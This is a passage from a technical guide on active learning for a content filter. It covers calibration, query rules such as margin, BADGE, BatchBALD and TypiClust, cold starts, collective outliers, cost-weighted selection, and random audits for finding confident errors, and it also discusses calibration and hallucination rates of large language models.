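| SVHN | 0.103 | 0.087 | 0.081 | 87.6% | 89.5% | 90.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.287 | 0.278 | 0.261 | 63.8% | 66.1% | 67.0% |
| CIFAR-10-LT | 0.299 | 0.289 | 0.262 | 61.9% | 63.4% | 65.0% |
| ImageNet | 0.240 | 0.235 | 0.223 | 60.1% | 60.7% | 61.0% |

The new rule beat least confidence on every dataset, though by less than one percentage point of accuracy on four of the six. It helped more at the start. After 10 of the 40 rounds on MNIST, its accuracy was 86.7%, compared with 83.1% for least confidence, and its ECE was 0.089, compared with 0.123. A quarter of the way through, least confidence was slightly worse calibrated than random selection on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10-LT, though it was better calibrated later.

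Even the better-calibrated scores here are not well calibrated. An ECE of 0.26 on CIFAR-10 means that confidence and accuracy differ by 26 points on average, so the scores need correcting before anyone uses them to set a threshold. Guo and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, trained on 45,000 labels, had an ECE below 0.05 before correction.

An alternative is to query by least confidence and recalibrate after every round. Bui and colleagues tried this on MNIST, training on 80% of the labels and fitting a temperature on the other 20%. Accuracy and ECE were both clearly worse than with their rule, which they attribute to the loss of training labels. This is plausible because the runs began with 20 labels and ended with 420, so the held-back fifth grew from 4 labels to 84. Four labels are also too few to fit a temperature reliably, for the reason that Mattei and Loureiro give. Most of the held-back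 labels belonged to images that the query rule had picked as doubtful, so the temperature may not have suited the rest of the pool. This is evidence against recalibrating with a few selected labels, but a project with thousands of randomly chosen labels could get a different result.

### What the guarantee assumes

Bui and colleagues also prove two theorems about their rule. The first is that the estimated calibration error approaches the true one as labels accumulate, even though the labelled samples are not chosen at random. The proof assumes that samples with the same predicted probabilities have the same mix of labels in the labelled set as in the pool. For example, if the model is right about 90% of the labelled comments to which it gave 90% confidence, it must also be right about 90% of the unlabelled comments with that confidence.

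There is reason to doubt the error estimate because it uses only the model's probabilities and ignores the content of the sample. A slang comment and an ordinary comment with the same probabilities therefore get the same estimated error. If the labelled comments are mostly ordinary, the estimate will be wrong for the slang comment.

The other reason is that the network has just trained on the labelled samples. If it classifies all of them correctly, the labelled samples that resemble a new sample all belong to the class it predicts for that sample. For two classes, a pool sample with 90% confidence then gets an estimated error of |1 − 0.9| + |0 − 0.1| = 0.2, and one with 60% confidence gets 0.8. The rule would therefore rank samples by least confidence, the method it was meant to improve on. The rule and least confidence gave different results in the experiments, so the networks presumably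 did not fit their labels that closely, but a large network with a small labelled set might.

The second theorem limits the calibration error on the pool. If the newly labelled samples have an average error of at most $\epsilon$ after training, then so does the rest of the pool, and the error on new data is at most $\epsilon$ plus a term that shrinks as the pool grows. For a pool the size of MNIST that term is only about 0.01, so the bound depends almost entirely on $\epsilon$. The argument is that the rule picked the worst samples, so the others cannot be worse on average. But the ranking comes from the model before retraining, while $\epsilon$ describes the model after it has trained on those samples. Training may reduce their error below that of the rest of the pool, so the experiments are better evidence for the rule than the theorem is.

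### Calibration labels chosen by the model

The 1,000 comments in the first table were a random sample. If the filter had instead chosen them for low confidence from a large pool, nearly all of them could have come from the 50–60% group, where the gap is 1 point. The forum would then have concluded that its filter was well calibrated. A temperature fitted to those labels would have stayed close to 1, so the 15-point gap at 80–90% would have remained.

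Choosing good questions requires calibrated confidence, and calibration requires representative labels, but the query rule makes the labels unrepresentative. A query threshold can make the poor calibration permanent, because a group whose estimated error is far too low never gets the labels that would correct the estimate. Guo and colleagues assume that the training, calibration and test data all come from the same distribution. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites an earlier finding that accuracy and calibration both deteriorate when the data distribution shifts.

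The simplest solution is a random audit, which means labelling some comments drawn at random, whatever their confidence. With the filter in the first table, an audit of 500 comments would include about 100 from the 80–90% group. If the true accuracy there is 70%, the measured accuracy will usually be within 9 points of it, which is close enough to detect the 15-point gap but not a 5-point gap. These labels have to stay out of the training set, so the audit would use up half of a 1,000-label budget. Statistical weights can correct for selection instead, but only if every comment had some chance of being chosen. A forum that only ranks comments by a two-class score can use a smaller audit, since it has no temperature to fit and only needs to look for groups in which the filter is unusually overconfident.

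### Calibration of language models

A base model, which has only learned to predict text, gives fairly well calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions and rewards it for answers that people prefer. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), this makes calibration worse even when accuracy improves. The paper partly blames the way developers score models. Most benchmarks give zero for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

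Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which developers use to improve reasoning, has a similar effect. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) measured an ECE above 0.3 on mathematical problems for every model it tested, mostly due to overconfidence. It also found that this training made the overconfidence worse.

The reward is a likely explanation. If a model gets a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, its stated confidence doesn't affect its reward. The Brier score adds a penalty equal to the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.30 if the model states 100% and 0.21, the lowest possible, if it states 70%. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*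 (2026) compared such rewards on three small models. Rewarding correctness alone produced the most overconfidence, and rewards based on the Brier score produced well-calibrated models.

Such a reward can only work on the confidence levels that a model states during training. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that reasoning models state a narrow range of confidences, which leaves reinforcement learning little to explore. The paper adds a step before reinforcement learning that teaches the model to use a wider range, with targets taken from the model's own sampled answers. This improved calibration on 16 benchmarks and made confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

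Models trained to follow instructions are also more confident in an answer when the prompt presents it as their own than when it presents it as the user's. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) treats this as a basic cause of their miscalibration. This bias matters for any labelling loop in which a model proposes a label and then judges whether it is right. Presenting the proposed label as someone else's might give a more useful score, and this would be easy to test.

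The clearest public evidence on the strongest current models concerns how often they guess. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, asks factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not fully correct, including partial answers and refusals, so it measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know. The October figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and the November figures from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The Gemini models ran at high effort and the others at maximum effort.

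| Model | Developer | Reported | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | October 2026 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | October 2026 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | October 2026 | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | October 2026 | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | November 2026 | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | November 2026 | 59% |

A model that knows more does not necessarily guess less. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, so its 11% rate means that about 5% of all its responses were wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 had a 50% rate and scored 48 on the benchmark's net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Together, these figures imply that it got about 65% right and 17% wrong. It knew more of the answers than Carbon but gave nearly four times as many wrong ones.

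The rate can also change greatly between model versions. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that, on an earlier edition of the test, it fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. On the current edition, the rate rose nine points with the next Astra. A team that replaces the model in its labelling loop should therefore repeat its calibration check.

A hallucination rate measures something different from ECE, because a model that guesses on every question could still be well calibrated if it attached a low probability to each guess. The rate still matters for loops that send people only the questions the model declines to answer. On these figures, such a loop would miss at least 59% of the questions that GPT-6.2 Astra fails to answer correctly, and perhaps as few as 4% of those that Gemini 4 Argon fails to answer correctly.

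## Choosing which samples to ask about

The simplest query rules score each sample separately, using only the model's probabilities for that sample.

### Three formulas

Let $p_{(1)}$ be the highest probability that a model gives to any class for a sample, and $p_{(2)}$ the second highest. Three formulas are common:

- Least confidence selects the sample with the largest $1 - p_{(1)}$.
- Margin selects the sample with the smallest $p_{(1)} - p_{(2)}$.
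- Entropy selects the sample with the largest $-\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$.

They can disagree when there are three or more classes, as with these three comments:

| Comment | Harmless | Insult | Threat | $1 - p_{(1)}$ | Margin | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.50 | **0.01** | 1.07 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.12 | **0.55** | 0.02 | 1.41 |
| C | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.19 | **1.54** |

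Margin picks A, because the filter gives "harmless" and "insult" nearly equal probabilities, even though its probability for "threat" is close to zero. Least confidence picks B, which has the lowest top probability. Entropy picks C, where no class has a probability near zero. With two classes, the formulas always pick the same sample, because each one then measures only how close the probabilities are to 50%.

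Margin suits a project that counts wrong decisions, because labels like the one for A help place the border between two classes. Entropy makes more sense if the project will use the whole set of probabilities. In image experiments from *Uncertainty Herding* (Bae, Oliveira and Sutherland, 2024), margin gave higher accuracy than entropy in 12 of 13 combinations of dataset and labelling budget. Four of the five datasets had at least 100 classes. With that many classes, small probabilities for dozens of implausible ones can produce a high entropy even when the model gives most of the probability to just two.

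### Pools and streams

With a pool, the program scores every comment before picking any, so the forum can ask about the 100 least confident predictions and know the number of questions in advance. A live stream, where each comment needs an immediate decision, requires a threshold instead, such as asking about any comment with a margin below 0.2. The number of questions then depends on the traffic. If 1% of 50,000 daily comments fall below the threshold, moderators get 500 questions a day, and a sudden increase in unfamiliar slang could double that.

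The forum could reset the threshold each morning to a level that would have selected a manageable number of the previous day's comments. It could also choose comments partly at random, with a higher chance of selecting those the filter is less sure about. This uses some labels on comments the filter is fairly sure about, but it keeps statistical weighting possible later. A third option is query by committee with two models, where the forum asks for a label whenever the models disagree about a comment.

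### Why the top hundred look alike

The filter gives similar comments similar probabilities. If one version of a borderline joke has a margin of 0.01, forty variants of it probably have margins close to that, and they all reach the top of the queue together. Labeling one might be enough for the filter to classify the other 39, but the scores stay the same until the forum retrains the filter at the end of the round. Retraining after every label would avoid the problem, but it would require a hundred training runs and long waits for the annotators.

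*BatchBALD* reports an experiment with a pool containing three slightly different copies of each handwritten digit image. When selecting ten images per round, choosing those with the highest BALD scores gave lower accuracy than choosing at random.

### Spreading out a batch

Most remedies need to measure how similar two samples are. They use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes from each sample, usually in its second-to-last layer. Samples with similar content should have embeddings close together.

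The simplest remedy is clustering. The forum could take the 1,000 comments with the smallest margins, sort their embeddings into 100 clusters, and label one comment from each. All forty versions of the joke would probably be in one or two clusters.

Requiring a minimum distance between chosen samples also spreads them out, without clustering. Zadimoghaddam and Fahrbach (2026), in *Introducing GIST*, describe a Google method that picks the highest-scoring sample, excludes everything within a set distance of it, and continues in the same way with the remaining samples. The method runs this process for many distances and keeps the best set. They prove that this set scores at least half as high as the best possible set on a measure that combines usefulness and spread. One version uses the margin as each sample's score. In their ImageNet tests, they chose the training set only once, so the results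 don't show how the method performs over repeated rounds of labelling.

Core-set selection drops confidence altogether. For each unlabelled sample, the program finds the distance to the nearest labelled one, and it picks the sample for which this distance is largest:

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x \in U} \; \min_{x' \in L} \lVert x - x' \rVert$$

Here $U$ is the pool and $L$ the labelled set. The program then treats $x^*$ as labelled and repeats the calculation until the batch is full. A copy of a chosen comment has a distance of zero, so the program won't choose it next. But the comment farthest from all the others may be a line of random keystrokes. The method also depends on good embeddings. Ash, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds*, found that core-set selection often did worse than random choice on complex images when the network's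 architecture was not designed for images.

Their own method, BADGE, combines uncertainty and content in one list of numbers. It works like this:

1. For each sample, assume that the model's preferred answer is correct.
2. Work out how training on that answer would change the last layer of the network. For class $i$, the change is proportional to $(p_i - 1)z$ if $i$ is the preferred class and to $p_i z$ otherwise, where $z$ is the sample's embedding. Joining these pieces gives one long vector per sample.
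3. Build the batch one sample at a time, at random, giving each sample a chance proportional to its squared distance from the nearest vector already in the batch.

A confident answer gives a short vector, because training on it would change little. With two classes and equally long embeddings, a comment with 55% confidence has a vector nine times as long as one with 95%. The vectors of confident comments therefore lie close together near zero, and once the batch contains one of these comments, the others are unlikely to be chosen. Near-copies of an uncertain comment already in the batch are also unlikely to be chosen, because their vectors are almost the same as its own. The true label may differ from the predicted one, but Ash and colleagues prove that any other label would cause a larger change, so the length of the vector never overstates a sample's effect on the last layer.

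BADGE generally matched or beat the best of six other rules in each setting tested, across seven datasets, three kinds of network and batches of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 samples. This consistency matters because a project can't try out several rules without paying for several sets of labels.

BatchBALD deals with duplicates by scoring the whole batch together. It measures how much all the labels in a batch would jointly tell us about the model's parameters, $\omega$:

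$$I(y_1, \dots, y_b; \omega) = H(y_1, \dots, y_b) - \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\left[H(y_1, \dots, y_b \mid \omega)\right]$$

Adding up BALD scores can overstate how much a set of labels would reveal. Suppose an ensemble has four members, each completely certain in its predictions. Members 1 and 2 classify a joke and a copy of it as threats, while members 3 and 4 classify both as harmless. Members 1 and 3 classify a slang comment as a threat, while members 2 and 4 classify it as harmless. Each comment has a BALD score of 1 bit, so the scores for any pair add up to 2 bits. The joke and its copy together provide only 1 bit, because the second label reveals nothing new about which members are right. The joke and the slang comment provide the full 2 bits, because their labels together identify a single member.

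Finding the best batch would mean checking every possible combination, so the program adds one sample at a time, always the one that raises the joint score most. This gets at least 63% of the best possible score. On handwritten digits, with ten images per round, BatchBALD typically needed 200 labels to reach 95% accuracy, compared with 250 when choosing the images with the highest BALD scores. BatchBALD takes a lot of computing time, though. Ten images with ten classes each have ten billion possible sets of labels, so the program has to estimate the joint score from a random sample of them. *Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning* (Rubashevskii, Kotova and Panov, 2023) describes a faster approximation for larger batches.

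### The cold start

All confidence-based rules have trouble in the first rounds, when a model trained on a dozen comments produces confidence scores that mean very little. A seed set with too much of one class can make this worse. *Enhancing Active Learning Performance with Initial Data Selection Based on Foundation Models* (2026) warns that such an imbalance can bias later choices.

Better confidence scores would not fix uncertainty sampling when labels are scarce, according to Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022) in *Active Learning on a Budget*. They trained a network on all the labels in CIFAR-10 and used its margins to choose images for a new network that started with 10 labels and got 10 more per round. Choosing the images with the smallest margins worked even worse than ordinary uncertainty sampling, so uncertain images were the wrong ones to learn from at that stage.

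They explain this with a simple model. Suppose 80% of comments are easy to learn and 20% are hard, and that a label in the hard group teaches the filter only a tenth as much about that group. If the error in each group falls exponentially with the number of labels, $m$, the total error under random selection is

$$E = 0.8\,e^{-0.8m} + 0.2\,e^{-0.1 \times 0.2m}$$

where $m$ is in arbitrary units. One more easy label lowers the error at a rate of $0.8\,e^{-0.8m}$, and one more hard label at a rate of $0.02\,e^{-0.02m}$. At the start, the easy label is worth 40 times as much. The two rates are equal at about $m = 4.7$, and after that the hard label is worth more. Real groups are not learned separately like this, since a label for one comment also affects others, but the model shows why the best choice can reverse.

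Their rule for small budgets, TypiClust, looks for typical samples instead of doubtful ones:

1. Train a network on the unlabelled pool to produce embeddings. This requires no human labels.
2. Sort the samples into as many clusters as there are existing labels plus new questions, so that enough clusters contain no labelled sample.
3. Take the largest of those unlabelled clusters, and from each one pick the sample with the smallest average distance to its 20 nearest neighbours.

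With 10 CIFAR-10 images chosen this way, a training method that also learns from unlabelled images reached 93.2% accuracy, far higher than with 10 random images. Results were worse without clusters, because the program picked many images that looked alike, and also when it picked a random image from each cluster instead of a typical one. With large labelling budgets, TypiClust did worse than uncertainty sampling.

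Bae and colleagues found the same reversal. The figures below are average gains or losses in accuracy compared with random selection, in percentage points. The researchers classified budgets as low, middle or high by hand.

| Rule | CIFAR-10: low | CIFAR-10: middle | CIFAR-10: high | CIFAR-100: low | CIFAR-100: middle | CIFAR-100: high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | −0.4 | −0.1 | +2.5 | −0.3 | −0.4 | +1.1 |
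| BADGE | −0.5 | +0.6 | +2.2 | −0.1 | −0.7 | +0.9 |
| Core-set | −2.7 | −13 | −10 | −4.5 | −11 | −9.6 |
| TypiClust | +3.7 | +4.9 | −0.8 | +3.3 | +1.8 | −0.1 |
| UHerding | +5.5 | +7.8 | +3.0 | +5.5 | +4.3 | +2.1 |

UHerding, the paper's own rule, shifts gradually from covering the pool to sampling by uncertainty. It multiplies each pool sample's uncertainty by its similarity to the nearest labelled sample, adds up the results, and picks the new sample that would raise this total most. In early rounds, temperature scaling makes nearly all the uncertainties equal, so the rule covers the pool evenly. The program fits the temperature on a held-back part of a small labelled set, which is an unreliable way to calibrate, but here the correction only has to flatten the scores of a poor model. As labels accumulate, the program narrows the distance within which samples count as similar, until each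 sample covers little more than itself and the rule becomes ordinary uncertainty sampling. UHerding had the best average in all 13 combinations of dataset and budget.

How many labels count as a small budget varies greatly. Machnio, Nielsen and Ghazi (2026), in *A Mechanism-Driven Theory of Phase Transitions in Active Learning*, divide labelling into three phases, in which typical samples, even coverage and uncertain samples work best in turn. They estimated these turning points:

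| Dataset | End of first phase (labels) | Start of third phase (labels) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 8,300 |
| Skin lesions (ISIC) | 7,000 | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 6,700 | 37,900 |
| CIFAR-100 with pretrained embeddings | 700 | 11,000 |

Most filters now start from a pretrained model, so the last row is probably the best guide for them, but even there uncertainty sampling did not become the best method until about 110 labels per class. A project can't copy these numbers directly, because the researchers found them by analysing labelling runs after they were complete. The evidence for the middle phase is also mixed. Machnio and colleagues report that core-set selection overtook TypiClust in that phase on CIFAR-100, while Bae and colleagues found core-set selection 11 points worse than random choice at middle budgets. Different embeddings and budget ranges may explain some of the disagreement.

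Other researchers have tried to detect when to switch. *How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited* (2023) proposes SelectAL, which tests whether a small-budget rule or a large-budget rule currently beats random choice. SelectAL requires many training runs and a fair number of held-out labels, and Bae and colleagues got very inconsistent answers when they tried to reproduce it. *DCoM* (2024) adjusts the rule to the model's current competence instead of the number of labels.

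Choosing typical samples doesn't always help, either. *Active In-Context Learning for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested several query rules on 20 tabular datasets, with up to 100 labels. The pretrained model took the labelled rows as examples in its input, so it needed no retraining. No rule was consistently best, and on several datasets random choice did at least as well as every rule.

A capable pretrained model may also make the cold start less severe. *SUGFW+* (2026) chooses the first medical images to label using the uncertainty of an existing image model that was not trained on the new task. Similarly, a forum could classify its comments with a general language model before anyone has labelled one, and use the model's confidence scores to choose comments for the first round.

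### Samples that stay uncertain

Uncertainty sampling assumes that labeling a sample will reduce the model's uncertainty. Roy and McCallum pointed out in *Toward Optimal Active Learning through Sampling Estimation of Error Reduction* that it often fails by selecting outliers, whose labels don't help with the bulk of the data. A single odd comment wastes only one label, but a large group of comments that the model can't learn to label could use up most of the labeling budget.

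In *Mind Your Outliers!* (2021), Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues found such groups in visual question answering, where a model answers questions about a picture. They tried eight active-learning rules with five models and four datasets, and found little or no improvement over random selection. The result was the same when they started with up to half the data labelled, so a cold start was not the cause.

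To find the cause, Karamcheti and colleagues trained a model on the whole pool and recorded its confidence in the correct answer to each question throughout training. For 25–30% of the questions, the confidence started low and stayed low. They read 100 of these from each of two datasets, and every one belonged to a recognisable group. Some questions required reading text in the picture, such as the first word on a car, or knowledge that the picture didn't provide. Others had several possible answers ("What is on the shelf?") or needed several steps of reasoning. They call these groups collective outliers.

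The query rules picked collective outliers early and in large numbers. Least confidence chose these questions because the models were unsure of the answers. BALD did no better, since dropout runs disagreed about them even though more labels would not have helped. Core-set selection chose them because they differed from the labeled questions. Removing half of the pool, mostly collective outliers, made active learning two to three times as efficient as random selection. Removing a quarter or a tenth helped less.

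This is good evidence that the outliers caused much of the damage, but it doesn't provide a usable remedy, because the researchers needed all the labels to identify which questions to remove. They also ranked questions by confidence multiplied by how much it varied during training. Very easy questions score low on this measure too, so some of the gain may have come from removing those. Which questions are unlearnable also depends on the model. Newer models can read text in photographs, so questions that require this would no longer be outliers for them.

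Later studies found similar problems elsewhere. *Investigating Multi-source Active Learning for Natural Language Inference* (2023) tested query rules on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. All the rules performed poorly, and the study looked for collective outliers as a possible reason. *Smart Cuts* (2025), on detecting software vulnerabilities, reports that training on the full dataset did not always beat training on part of it, and proposes pruning examples that stay hard to learn.

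A more practical approach is to give outliers their own class. *Training Ensembles with Inliers and Outliers for Semi-supervised Active Learning* (2023) found that a classifier trained with an extra "outlier" class selected noticeably fewer outliers, even without a separate filtering step. On the forum, annotators could have a button for "impossible to tell from this comment alone". After a few dozen uses, the filter could start to recognise such comments and leave them out of the labelling queue. They would still appear on the live site, though, where a moderator might have to decide about them.

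### Weighing the harm of an error

None of the formulas so far distinguishes between a missed threat and a deleted joke. Suppose the forum decides that missing a threat is 20 times as bad as removing a harmless comment, which has a cost of 1. If a comment has probability $p$ of being a threat, leaving it up has an expected cost of $20p$ and removing it $1 - p$. The filter should choose the cheaper action, so the expected cost of its decision is

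$$\min(20p,\; 1 - p)$$

The expected cost is largest, at about 0.95, when $p = 1/21$, or about 5%. At 50% it is only 0.5, because the filter would remove the comment and be wrong half the time. A forum that ranks comments by expected cost would therefore ask first about those with about a 5% chance of being threats, many of which uncertainty sampling would never reach. This ranking depends heavily on calibration at low probabilities. If the true rate among those comments is 0.5%, annotators will read about 200 of them for every threat they find.

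This ranking is based only on the comment itself, but a training label also affects later decisions. Roy and McCallum's method estimates that effect. For each candidate, the program adds the sample to the training set with one possible label, retrains the model, and estimates the expected loss over the rest of the pool. It repeats this for the other possible labels and averages the results, weighted by the model's current probabilities for those labels. It then picks the candidate with the lowest average. The loss can be any measure of how bad an error is, so the forum could use its own.

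Roy and McCallum tested the method with ordinary measures of error, which don't treat some mistakes as more harmful than others. In text classification, the method reached 85% of full performance with a quarter of the labels that a committee-based rule needed. They used naive Bayes, which is quick to update with a single new example. Retraining a large neural network for every candidate in a pool of a million comments is infeasible, so the forum would have to shortlist perhaps a hundred candidates with a faster rule and estimate the loss on a few hundred other comments.

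For self-driving cars, Rajendran, Ollier and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-aware Active Learning with Perceptual Ambiguity and Severity Assessment*, propose asking annotators about harm directly. An annotator labels a traffic light and then rates the likely consequences of misclassifying it as negligible, light, severe or fatal. Unless the answer is "negligible", the annotator also marks anything visible that could cause a mistake, such as bad weather or an obstructed camera. Safety experts set a weight for each of these factors in advance. The criticality score is

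$$\text{criticality} = s \sum_k f_k e_k$$

where $s$ is the severity, $f_k$ is 1 if factor $k$ is present and 0 if not, and $e_k$ is its weight. With a severity of 3 and weights of 2 for fog and 1 for a dirty lens, an image with both would score 9. A small additional model learns to predict how severe and how ambiguous unlabelled images are. The query rule then averages criticality and ambiguity with the main model's entropy and a measure of how unusual the image is.

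The same team suggests testing the result with a safety-weighted accuracy, in which each image has a weight from 1 to 4 based on its risk. If a classifier gets three images of weight 1 right and one of weight 4 wrong, its ordinary accuracy is 75% but its safety-weighted accuracy is 43%.

This is a position paper that describes a planned experiment but reports no results, and the scoring has some weaknesses. If the annotator sees no reason for a mistake, the criticality is zero, even for a red light at a busy crossing. A network can fail on an image that looks clear to a person, so the score could be zero for some of the most dangerous errors. Averaging can also rank a strange but harmless image above a dangerous one. Multiplying the chance of an error by the harm it would cause, as in the forum example, avoids this. The model that predicts severity also has its own cold start, because it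 begins with few labels.

### Which rule suits which situation

| Situation | Reasonable choice | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| A few labels per class | TypiClust with pretrained embeddings | A rare class may have no typical sample, so add known examples by hand |
| Unclear whether the budget is small or large | UHerding | It needs good embeddings and some labels held back for the temperature |
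| Many labels, small batches | Margin | Near-duplicates, if the batches grow |
| Many labels, large batches | BADGE, or margin with a minimum distance | Embeddings that don't reflect what matters for the task |
| An ensemble or dropout model, about ten questions per round | BatchBALD | Computing time rises steeply with batch size |
| A live stream | Margin with a threshold reset to fit the budget | Sudden changes in traffic |
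| Many questions that nobody can answer from the sample | Any of the above, plus an "impossible to tell" class | Annotators may use it for comments that are merely difficult |
| One kind of error is much worse | Expected cost | Poor calibration at low probabilities |

Random selection is a sensible default for a project with fewer than about 100 labels and no good embeddings, and it requires almost no computation.

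## Finding the errors the model is sure about

Confident errors are wrong answers that the model gives a high probability, so uncertainty sampling rarely selects those examples for labeling. Researchers also call these errors unknown unknowns.

Gaps in the training data are a common cause of confident errors. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a classifier trained on black dogs and on white and brown cats. Colour alone separates the two classes, so the classifier can ignore noses and whiskers and confidently label a white dog as a cat. The forum's filter could fail in the same way on a threat phrased in cooking terms if those terms appear in its training set only in harmless comments.

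### Why more rounds may not help

One might expect the loop to correct such a mistake sooner or later, since every round adds labels and retrains the model. Dasgupta and Hsu (2008), in *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning*, give a simple example in which it never does. Each sample is a point on a line, and the classifier chooses a threshold and calls everything to the right of it positive. The points lie in four groups:

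| Group, from left to right | Share of the data | True class | Errors with the learned threshold | Errors with the best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45% | Negative | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 5% | Positive | 5% | 0 |
| Third | 5% | Left half negative, right half positive | 0 | 2.5% |
| Fourth | 45% | Positive | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | 5% | 2.5% |

If the seed set comes entirely from the two large groups at the ends, the first threshold falls between them, inside the third group at the centre of the line. Uncertainty sampling selects the point nearest the threshold for labelling, which is also in the third group. The label moves the threshold slightly, and the next point selected is from the same group. The threshold eventually settles in the middle of the third group, where it misclassifies the whole second group. A threshold between the first and second groups would make half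 as many errors.

Adding more labels never fixes this, because none of them comes from the second group. By then the classifier also gets every labelled point right, so the problem doesn't show up in its training data. A more flexible classifier could in principle classify all four groups correctly, but it would also need a label from the second group to learn that the group is positive.

A larger seed set helps if the missing group is fairly big. Ten random labels have a 60% chance of missing a group that makes up 5% of the data, and 50 labels have an 8% chance. But if the group makes up only 0.1% of the data, 50 labels have a 95% chance of missing it. Dasgupta and Hsu expect the problem to be worse for real data, which have many dimensions and so more places where a group can be missed.

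The bias in the labelled set is not always harmful. When Dasgupta and Hsu tried margin sampling on handwritten digits, its error rate appeared to fall below that of a classifier trained on all the labels, which they attributed to luck.

### What a random audit can find

Suppose the forum's filter has classified 100,000 comments, with these results:

| Filter's confidence | Comments | Share wrong | Errors |
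|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2,000 | 40% | 800 |
| High | 98,000 | 0.5% | 490 |

Labelling all 2,000 doubtful comments finds 800 errors and none of the other 490. To find any of those, someone has to read comments that the filter is sure about. If a share $p$ of the confident answers is wrong, the chance that a random audit of $n$ of them contains no errors is

$$(1 - p)^n$$

For 300 comments this is 0.995³⁰⁰, or 0.22, so more than one audit in five would come back clean. A 95% chance of seeing at least one error takes about 600 comments, which would contain three errors on average. The number of labels grows quickly as errors become rarer:

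| Share of confident answers that are wrong | Chance that 300 labels show no error | Labels for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Almost zero | 59 |
| 1% | 5% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 22% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 74% | 2,995 |

The table also shows that an audit that finds no errors can still miss many of them. After 300 correct answers in a row, an error rate of 1% is still plausible, which would mean 980 errors among the forum's confident comments.

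The cases a classifier misses are harder to find when the class is rare. Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, in *Beat the Machine* (2011), consider a classifier that is right about 95% of hate-speech pages and 95% of harmless ones. If one web page in 1,000 contains hate speech, a person would have to read about 20,000 random pages to find one that the classifier missed, and those pages would include roughly 1,000 harmless ones that it wrongly flagged.

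A simple way to keep auditing is to reserve a fixed share of each round's labels for random comments. OpenAI mixed random and selected samples in this way for its harmful-content filter. With 2,000 labels per round and a 10% share, the forum would audit 200 confident comments per round, or 600 after three rounds. In the example, those 200 labels would find about one error the model is sure about, while 200 labels on doubtful comments would find about 80 errors it is unsure about. Random labels are a poor choice if the forum only wants to find as many errors as possible, but that one error may be the first sign of a whole group.

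Random audits also help with security. Someone who can raise the filter's confidence in an item can keep it from review, but raising the confidence doesn't change the item's chance of selection in a random audit. If the forum audits 600 of the 98,000 comments, each has a 0.6% chance of selection. One hidden comment will probably escape, but if someone hides 1,000, the audit has a 99.8% chance of including at least one. This works only if they can't predict which comments will be drawn.

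### Sampling group by group

A uniform audit takes few comments from small groups, even when a group is full of errors. Suppose that 200 of the 490 confident errors are slang threats, and that they are all in a cluster of 1,000 similar comments. A uniform audit of 600 comments has a 29% chance of including none of the threats. If the forum instead sorts its confident comments into 60 clusters and labels ten from each, the chance of missing them falls to 11%. Finding two errors among a cluster's ten labeled comments would also show that the cluster needs attention. To estimate the overall error rate from these labels, the forum would have to weight each cluster's results by its size.

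Dasgupta and Hsu's remedy for the missed group uses clusters too, but it decides how finely to divide the data as the labels come in. A program first arranges the unlabelled samples in a tree, from one cluster that holds everything down to single samples. People label a few random samples, and where a cluster turns out to contain a mixture of classes, the program splits it. A cluster's chance of getting the next label is proportional to

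$$w_v \times u_v$$

where $w_v$ is its share of the data and $u_v$ is a cautious upper estimate of the share of its samples outside the majority class. A cluster that looks pure therefore gets fewer labels, but it still gets some, because a few matching labels can't prove that it is pure.

They tested how fast this finds rare classes on a set of 43,500 records in seven classes, the smallest with about six records. Random sampling needed over 8,000 labels to find at least one example of every class, while their method needed 880.

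Cluster-based sampling can waste labels on ambiguous samples. Dasgupta and Hsu describe two equally large clusters, one with 5% of its samples in the minority class and one with 50%. The second gets ten times as many labels. If it consists of jokes that moderators would always disagree about, splitting it further achieves nothing, while a few more labels in the first cluster might have isolated all its exceptions. The clusters also have to reflect the classes. On newsgroup messages, raw word counts gave poor clusters, so Dasgupta and Hsu had to try other ways of representing the text. If a forum's embeddings scatter threats written in slang among harmless comments, the method would do no better than a uniform audit.

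### Paying people to beat the model

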